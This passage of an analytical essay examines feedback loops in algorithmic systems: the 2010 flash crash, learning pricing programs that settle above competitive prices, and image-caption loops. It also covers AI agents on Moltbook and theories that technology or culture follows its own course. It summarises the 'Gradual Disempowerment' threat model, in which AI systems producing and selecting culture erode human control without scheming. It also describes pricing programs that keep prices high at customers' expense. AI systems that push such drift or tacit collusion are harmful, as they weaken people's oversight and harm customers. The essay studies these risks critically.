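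Prosecutors blamed the flash crash partly on Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London. In 2015 they charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of letting them go through. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that he pleaded guilty the next year to charges that he had contributed to the crash. Yet the official investigation had found no manipulation behind it, according to a newspaper account quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

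Before Sarao pleaded guilty, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the prosecutors' theory on the full record of orders in *The Flash Crash* (2016). They found that his false orders were far from the current price and that imbalances among such orders had almost no relation to later price changes. They judged him very unlikely to have caused the crash but couldn't rule out that other firms' programs had reacted to his orders. His guilty plea settles his legal responsibility but not whether those programs reacted to him. When he was sentenced, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

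The cause of the recovery is also disputed. During the five-second pause, traders could enter or cancel orders but no orders could be filled, and trading restarted with an auction. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with bringing buyers back. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some trades had been arriving later and later, and that prices began to recover just after the system started labelling these reports as delayed. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again, though the pause may also have been necessary.

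On any of these accounts, the programs' rules and the shortage of buyers explain the speed of the fall better than any change in what people thought the companies were worth. Human judgments of value still limited how long it lasted. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., because anyone who thought a share was worth $40 could profit by buying it for less. A feed has no equivalent correction, because no outsider makes money by restoring the mix someone would have preferred when it shows her too many quarrels.

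### Pricing programs that learn

The programs in both of these cases followed fixed rules. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied programs that learned to set prices by trial and error. These programs used Q-learning, the method that sometimes got stuck cooperating in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Each was designed to maximise its own firm's long-run profit, couldn't communicate with its rival and started with no information about the market.

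The program keeps a table with an estimate, *Q*, of how much each price will eventually earn in each situation. After every sale period it updates one entry:

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit now + δ × best *Q* in the new situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on the future. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the highest estimate in the new situation is 6. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6), or 5.15. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random.

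The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. Their prices stayed somewhat below what a monopoly would charge. Prices were lower with three or four firms than with two, but still well above the competitive price.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues let two pricing programs settle, then forced one to cut its price for one period. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted this as punishment. If undercutting a rival starts a price war, neither firm has a reason to undercut. This mattered to them because high prices might otherwise come from programs that had failed to find the most profitable strategy, which firms would soon replace.

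A later replication, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), casts doubt on this interpretation. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same kind of market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The programs settled at about 1.78 on average, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When the researchers switched off learning and forced a price cut, nearly every pair showed the same apparent punishment. The researchers then ran further tests on the same programs.

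| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one program to raise its price | The other cut its price, just as it did after a price cut, in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Start the pair from every possible combination of prices | In 914 pairs, all of them led back to the same pattern |
| Pair programs that had trained with different partners | The excess over the competitive price fell by 80 per cent |
| Calculate the most profitable way to depart from the usual price | It would have raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average |

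A program that starts a price war after its rival raises its price isn't specifically punishing betrayal. The more serious problem with explaining high prices by punishment is that undercutting remains profitable, so the punishment doesn't deter it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the best alternative.

The two studies differ on how often this happens. In the original, about half the sessions ended with neither program able to gain by departing from the usual price, compared with one of the 1,024 pairs in the replication. Different training conditions or measures may account for some of the gap. The replication used the original training conditions for only five pairs, so a larger exact replication would help explain it.

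The test with new partners is the most relevant to path dependence. Programs that trained together developed a convention that was useless with other programs, much as two people might each learn to step to a particular side when they meet in a corridor. Chance in training therefore influenced which convention a pair reached, but it had less influence on the general result, since most pairs ended up with high prices.

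This case is also limited as evidence about unwanted outcomes, because the programs were pursuing the goal their owners had set. Nobody told the programs to collude, but the owners asked for profit and got more of it than competition would have given them, at their customers' expense. This is closer to the steering view than the textbook spiral was, although nobody chose how the programs raised prices.

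How pricing programs learn can also affect the prices they set. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which programs arrived at competitive prices when they learned what every possible price would have earned. Programs that saw only the result of the price they had charged, and drew mistaken conclusions from it, arrived at higher prices. A firm might choose between these methods for convenience, without realising that the choice could affect what its customers pay.

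### Pricing programs in real markets

Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Most firms don't disclose how their pricing software works, and few would tolerate the learning process in the experiment, which took hundreds of thousands of rounds. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) considers such learning impractical in a live market and suggests that firms would instead train each program against a copy of itself before using it. Programs from different firms would then start competing without having trained together, and the high prices might not survive. They could return if the programs kept learning. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs with new partners and let them keep learning, coordination partly recovered after tens of thousands of rounds.

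The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both seemed to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the interaction between the programs matters. But the researchers had to infer adoption from the stations' pricing behaviour, and they couldn't tell whether the programs punished a rival's price cuts or had only stopped cutting prices themselves.

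Regulators would have similar trouble. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* reports that a proposed audit can miss inflated prices if the auditor doesn't know the sellers' true costs, because a high price looks competitive for a firm with high costs. Customers do limit prices somewhat in all these markets. When petrol gets more expensive, people drive less or go elsewhere, and the programs' profits fall. The simulated markets can't show how strong this limit is, because the programs could choose only from a short list of prices that ended just above the monopoly level.

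### Programs that feed each other words and pictures

Generative models can form loops without any such limit. Arend Hintze and colleagues connected an image generator to a model that writes captions. The generator drew a picture from a written prompt, the captioning model described it, and the description became the next prompt. Loops that started from very different prompts drifted towards a few stock scenes, such as lighthouses in storms and grand interiors.

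A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and the generator fills the gaps with something plausible. Suppose an unusual detail has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round, and a common one 99 per cent. After 20 rounds, the unusual detail has about a 12 per cent chance of remaining, and the common one about 82 per cent. The training data probably determine which details count as common, so human taste has some influence through the pictures people once made and shared. But nobody chooses between pictures during the loop, which runs until the researchers stop it. A recommender's users do choose, though only among the items it shows them.

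Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, seemed to offer a much larger example. Its members are AI agents, and people are only supposed to watch. Within days, agents appeared to be founding a religion and discussing their own consciousness, and many observers thought this behaviour had emerged among the agents themselves.

The agents have human owners, however, who can tell them what to post. Ning Li looked for signs of this in the timing of posts. The software that many agents use activates them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person has intervened. None of the viral episodes Li examined could be traced to an agent that was clearly acting alone. Timing is imperfect evidence, since an owner can also write instructions in advance for the agent to follow on schedule.

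Moltbook is therefore a worse test of what agents do among themselves than the simulated networks of language-model agents described earlier, where researchers controlled every instruction. A better test would be to run two copies of the network with the same agents, let owners send instructions in only one, and compare which topics spread.

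## Theories of platforms as self-sustaining systems

The two booksellers' programs pushed the price of a textbook into the millions, although neither seller wanted that. Some writers think that technology in general, or culture as a whole, can also follow a course of its own, though they mean different things by this.

A system can have goals, as people and companies do. Someone who wants to reach the library will find another route if the bridge is closed. A system can also behave as if it had a goal without having one. A thermostat brings the room back to 20 degrees whether an open window or cold weather has cooled it. And a system can maintain a stable pattern without aiming at anything. A traffic jam can outlast the accident that caused it by hours, because cars join at the back as fast as others leave at the front.

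A ranking model resembles a thermostat in that it keeps working toward the same target when conditions change. If engineers ban one kind of clickbait, a model that scores posts by predicted clicks will put the next most clickable posts at the top. It is much harder to show that a whole platform, including its users, creators, engineers and advertisers, does anything similar.

### Technology with its own momentum

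The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that technology had become autonomous. He called the mechanism self-augmentation, in which each technique creates problems that people solve with more technique. X's ranking may be an example. Its heavy weight on replies brought users more ragebait, and in July 2026 the company responded by adding the boost for predicted replies to friends. But X had also cut the weight on a reply, which added no new technique. Technical problems can be solved in more than one way, so Ellul's account must also explain why people keep choosing to add more technique.

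The philosopher Hans Jonas put more emphasis on the effects of earlier steps. In a passage that Reyburn quotes in *What machines want*, Jonas wrote that a technological process, once begun, "takes the law of action out of our hands", because the facts it has created determine how it continues. On a platform, those facts would include users' follow lists and the skills creators have learned. This account describes path dependence and doesn't require technology to have goals.

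In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described a related process he called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. This process also doesn't require the technology to have goals. For example, a company that sets out to please its listeners but can easily measure only how long they listen may come to treat long listening as its purpose.

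Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, came closer to attributing goals to technology in *What Technology Wants* (2010). By "wants" he meant tendencies, like a plant's tendency to grow towards the light, and he argued that technology behaves as if it had goals. He was also more optimistic than the others, because he thought technology on balance gives people more choices.

Reyburn objects that machines want nothing, and that rivalry among the people who build them drives what Ellul called self-augmentation. This is a fair objection to Kelly's language, but it is weaker against Jonas and Winner because the mechanisms they describe depend on what people do. Rivalry could also produce a course that none of the rivals controls.

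### Competition that nobody can leave

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes how this can happen. Moloch is an ancient god whose name the poet Allen Ginsberg used for the destructive side of civilisation. Alexander uses it for "multipolar traps", in which competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Those who do so prosper, and the others have to follow or drop out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, they have all lost what they valued and nobody has an advantage.

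Suppose two video apps share 100 hours of viewing, 50 each, and both have feeds that people are glad to have watched. If one switches to a feed that is harder to stop watching, it gets 60 hours and the other gets 40. If both switch, they are back at 50 hours each, and viewers have worse feeds. Each app therefore gains ten hours by switching, whatever the other does.

Alexander personifies this process to emphasize that no agent is in charge. He is describing stable dynamics without goals. He also says that spare resources, physical limits, coordination and the need to please people can hold the process back. For example, a coffee grower can't let quality fall too far, because customers would stop buying. Competition serves customers only until a firm finds a way to profit without pleasing them. Platforms may do this with moreish content, which holds people's attention after they have stopped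 enjoying themselves.

The argument is harder to apply to the largest platforms, which have resources to spare. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the essay seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95 per cent selfish. In the example, an owner who cared somewhat about viewers could keep the better feed as long as 40 hours of viewing covered the app's costs. Facebook was highly profitable in 2020, when Zuckerberg declined to launch a ranking change if it reduced engagement much. He may have feared losing ground to competitors, but the company's survival hardly depended on that decision.

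### Machines that select culture

The posts, songs and ideas that people copy from each other can also compete. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) treats culture as an evolving system with three processes: variation produces new cultural traits, transmission passes them on, and selection makes some more common than others. Recommenders select among existing traits by choosing what people see and whom they meet, but they don't add new ones. For instance, the paper cites research which found that Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow mostly benefited users who were already the most popular.

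Selection of this kind can spread something that most people would rather not copy. Suppose 10 per cent of posts on a platform are hostile, and each reader is 10 per cent less likely to copy a hostile post than a non-hostile one. With equal exposure, the hostile share falls to about 1.3 per cent after 20 rounds of copying. If ranking shows hostile posts to 25 per cent more readers, each round multiplies the ratio of hostile to non-hostile posts by 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125, and the hostile share rises to about 54 per cent after 20 rounds.

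Nobody in the example intends to create a hostile platform. *Technohybridism* (2026) compares the process to language change, which the linguist Rudi Keller describes as the unintended result of many intentional acts. People choose their words to be understood or to impress, and the language changes without anyone planning it.

The 25 per cent in the example is assumed, and researchers have yet to establish similar figures for real platforms. Brinkmann and colleagues call their list of possible effects "tentative conjectures" and say that working out how much cultural change is due to algorithms remains an open challenge. One difficulty is that people have always used tools to pass on culture, so there is no obvious baseline without them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still treats the trade-off between engagement and cultural diversity as an open question.

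A change in what people see may also not last. *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a 2022 experiment in which people imitated a better strategy found by AI, but later learners didn't adopt it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports a more durable case. None of the 195 people in the first generation discovered the best strategy for a task, yet people could learn and preserve it once it had been discovered. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) lists conditions for lasting change, including that the new behaviour is easy to learn and that people can see it works better.

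An angry style of posting probably meets both conditions, since it is easy to imitate and everyone can see how many likes it gets. But if its only advantage is the reach that ranking gives it, people may drop it when the ranking changes. The strategies in the experiments, by contrast, worked better whether or not a machine was still promoting them.

### Culture that depends less on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from a similar view of culture and ask what has kept it roughly in line with human interests. Part of their answer is that beliefs and practices have always needed people to carry them. Useful ones, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ones could spread too, but they tended to disappear along with any community they ruined.

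They argue that AI could remove this limit, because it can make, spread and select cultural material itself. Selection would then favour whatever AI systems can easily process and pass on. AI output also enters the training data of later systems, which creates a feedback loop. Their early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models from other companies could imitate it after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney entertaining or alarming, so the case is better evidence that the loop exists than that it can run without human interest.

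Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires AI systems to scheme. Each system could follow its instructions correctly while the culture as a whole drifted away from what people want, so this account, too, does not depend on the systems sharing a goal.

The argument doesn't yet apply fully to recommenders, because advertisers pay for feeds that people look at. A platform whose users all left would lose its income, even if its software kept running. Kulveit and colleagues expect this dependence on people to weaken if AI systems become a growing part of the audience and creators start to cater to them, as many already cater to ranking algorithms. They propose measuring, among other things, the share of widely consumed content made by people rather than AI systems. This would track human participation but not drift from what people want, since listeners might sincerely prefer a song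 written by AI. Researchers would also have to ask people about their preferences.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this scenario contains feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. The Australian and British campaigns for a choice of feed are examples of such resistance. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and whether governments could protect culture. They argue that these defences could fail, partly because a state strong enough to protect culture from AI would also gain power over its citizens. The two papers therefore disagree about how strong the resistance would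 be, and neither measures it.

### Recommenders as traps

Between 2011 and 2016, the anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork with people who built music recommenders in the United States. They often talked about "hooking" or capturing users. *Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) develops this metaphor by comparing recommenders to animal traps. To build a trap, a hunter has to study an animal's habits and design something the animal will walk into by itself. The trap then works in the hunter's absence. On this account, a recommender serves its designers' goals and has none of its own.

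Seaver also describes how the goals changed. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers judged a recommender by how well it predicted the ratings people would give. The usual measure was the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If three predictions are wrong by 1, 1 and 2 stars, the error is √(6/3), or about 1.4 stars. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had reduced this error by 10 per cent, but never used the winning algorithm.

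By then Netflix was moving from mailing DVDs to streaming, and it wanted people to keep watching and paying. Researchers had also found that people rate the same film differently on different days, and that beyond a certain point better predictions didn't make users more satisfied. Streaming produced detailed logs of what people played, skipped and abandoned. Companies began to measure how long users stayed and to treat staying as a sign of satisfaction, much as Winner's idea of reverse adaptation would predict. The chief scientist of one music service told Seaver that the service had measured "every single change" for its effect on listening and retention. He saw no conflict between serving listeners and getting them addicted.

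Seaver goes further and calls infrastructure "a trap in slow motion". As recommenders spread online, they become part of everyone's environment. Their developers are caught too, because investors judge their companies by the same retention figures. At this scale, the trap begins to look like a stable pattern that no single designer controls. But Seaver studied developers, so his evidence is much stronger on what they intended than on how effectively they kept users.

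### When an outcome helps to explain itself

All these accounts risk a mistake that the philosopher Jon Elster criticised in the social sciences around 1980. Functional explanations account for something by its benefits. For example, if quarrels among workers benefit their employer, a sociologist might conclude that this is why the workers quarrel. Elster objected that the benefit explains the quarrels only if it feeds back to keep them going, and that writers often don't show that it does. In biology, natural selection provides this feedback. Sharp teeth help a wolf to survive and have cubs, which inherit them. Anyone who explains a social pattern by its benefits has to show what provides the feedback.

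The claim that feeds are hostile because hostility keeps platforms in business leaves out how this benefit makes feeds hostile. Retention tests could explain it. Suppose engineers test 100 small changes to the ranking, half of which make the feed slightly more hostile and half slightly calmer. If 30 of the hostile changes and 20 of the calmer ones raise retention, and the company keeps all 50, the feed becomes more hostile. It does so because hostility retains users, even if nobody at the company ever looks at how hostile the posts are.

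Elster reserved functional explanation for benefits that the people involved don't intend or recognise. Once managers learn why a ranking change works and keep it, their decision explains why it persists. The explanation for Facebook's ranking after 2018 shifted from a functional one to a managers' decision as staff reported what the ranking was rewarding.

Advertising creates a second loop, in which engagement brings in money and the money pays for more work on engagement. This can help explain why companies that hold attention survive and grow, but not why the attention goes to quarrels rather than cooking. Advertisers who dislike appearing beside quarrels may even push companies to show fewer of them.

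Retraining is a third loop, but it sustains the recommendation of certain items rather than the companies themselves. It can also undo a pattern of recommendations, as it did in YouTube's sidebar when bots with far-right histories switched to watching centrist videos.

Other parts of these theories propose feedback loops that nobody has demonstrated. Ellul's account doesn't establish why people answer technical problems with more technology. Nobody has measured whether ranking selects cultural traits strongly enough to outweigh people's own choices over many years, or whether a culture made by machines would reinforce itself without human interest. These claims may be true, but a pattern's persistence is not enough to support them.

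### Decisions by companies and owners

A rival account is that companies and owners decide the direction their platforms take. In 2019, for example, YouTube chose to reduce recommendations of borderline videos that its system had been recommending. The reported fall in viewing from such recommendations is YouTube's own figure. YouTube also said at the time that the change would affect less than 1 per cent of its videos, so it probably reduced overall engagement only slightly. The change shows that a company can override its recommender, but not that it would do so if engagement would fall sharply.

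In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had boosted posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, by a factor of 1,000 after one of his posts about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by President Biden. If the report is right, neither users' tastes nor ranking for engagement explains the extra reach. The report relied on people inside the company, and outsiders couldn't check how large the boost was in practice or how long it lasted.

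The evidence for 2024 is less direct. A researcher who worked with Mark Andrejevic to study prominent political accounts on X describes a sudden change around 13 July, when a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump. According to the researcher's article, republished by The News Minute, views of Musk's posts rose by 138 per cent, reposts by 238 per cent and likes by 186 per cent, far more than for other accounts. Right-leaning accounts also gained more visibility than progressive ones.

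Someone at X may have changed the ranking that day. But an assassination attempt and Musk's endorsement would also have made people more interested in his posts. If the percentages compare averages for similar sets of posts, reposts per view rose by about 42 per cent (3.38/2.38) and likes per view by about 20 per cent. Showing his posts to more people wouldn't be expected to make each viewer more likely to respond, so greater interest probably accounts for some of the rise. Engagement ranking would then have spread the posts further without anyone changing it. To separate these causes, researchers would need X's records of changes to its ranking, or a comparison of Musk's reach in ranked and chronological feeds that month.

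X's 2026 releases can't settle either case, because they describe a later system and outsiders can't confirm that X uses it. They are better evidence of the choices the company routinely makes. For example, the boost for little-known authors is the company's choice, not a prediction about the user. If Bier was right about how much the boost for friends reduced ragebait, the company quickly weakened a pattern that might have looked like the platform's natural course.

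An owner's decision can also start a pattern that a feedback loop then sustains without further action from him. For example, people who followed Musk because of a boost in 2023 might still have been following him in July 2024, and their responses would have helped his posts spread.

### What would count against each account

Some of these theories are loose enough to fit almost any outcome. For each one, the table gives a result that its supporters should find hard to explain.

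| Account | Whose goals, if any | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ellul, Jonas and Winner | None are needed | Companies or governments remove or redesign recommenders at little cost, and nothing similar replaces them |
| Kelly | Technology behaves as if it had goals | Platforms that develop separately, under different laws and owners, go in unrelated directions |
| Alexander | Each competitor's own, but none for the whole | Platforms in close competition give up engagement to satisfy users, and keep their audience and income |
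| Brinkmann and colleagues | None for the culture as a whole | Ranking changes what people see but not what they go on making and copying |
| Seaver | The designers' | Companies stop selecting changes for retention, and users stay just as long and find it no easier to leave |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None for the culture as a whole | Machines make and select most culture, which still matches what people want on reflection |
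| Companies and owners decide | The company's or owner's | Owners with different aims end up with the same feeds, or cannot change them when they try |

Companies could check several of these with records they already have. For retention tests, they would need to compare the changes they rejected with those they kept. If the rejected changes would have made feeds just as hostile, selection for retention can't explain a rise in hostility.

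Musk's purchase of Twitter offers an imperfect test of the last row, since the same platform passed to an owner with different aims. Before the purchase, Huszár and colleagues found that ranking favoured the right in most of the countries they studied. Afterwards, Gauthier and colleagues found a conservative tilt in the United States. A similar tilt before and after the sale would suggest that the owner's politics wasn't the main cause. But the earlier study measured the reach of politicians' tweets, and the later one measured the share of posts in users' feeds. X also changed its ranking between the two studies, so the similarity could be a coincidence.
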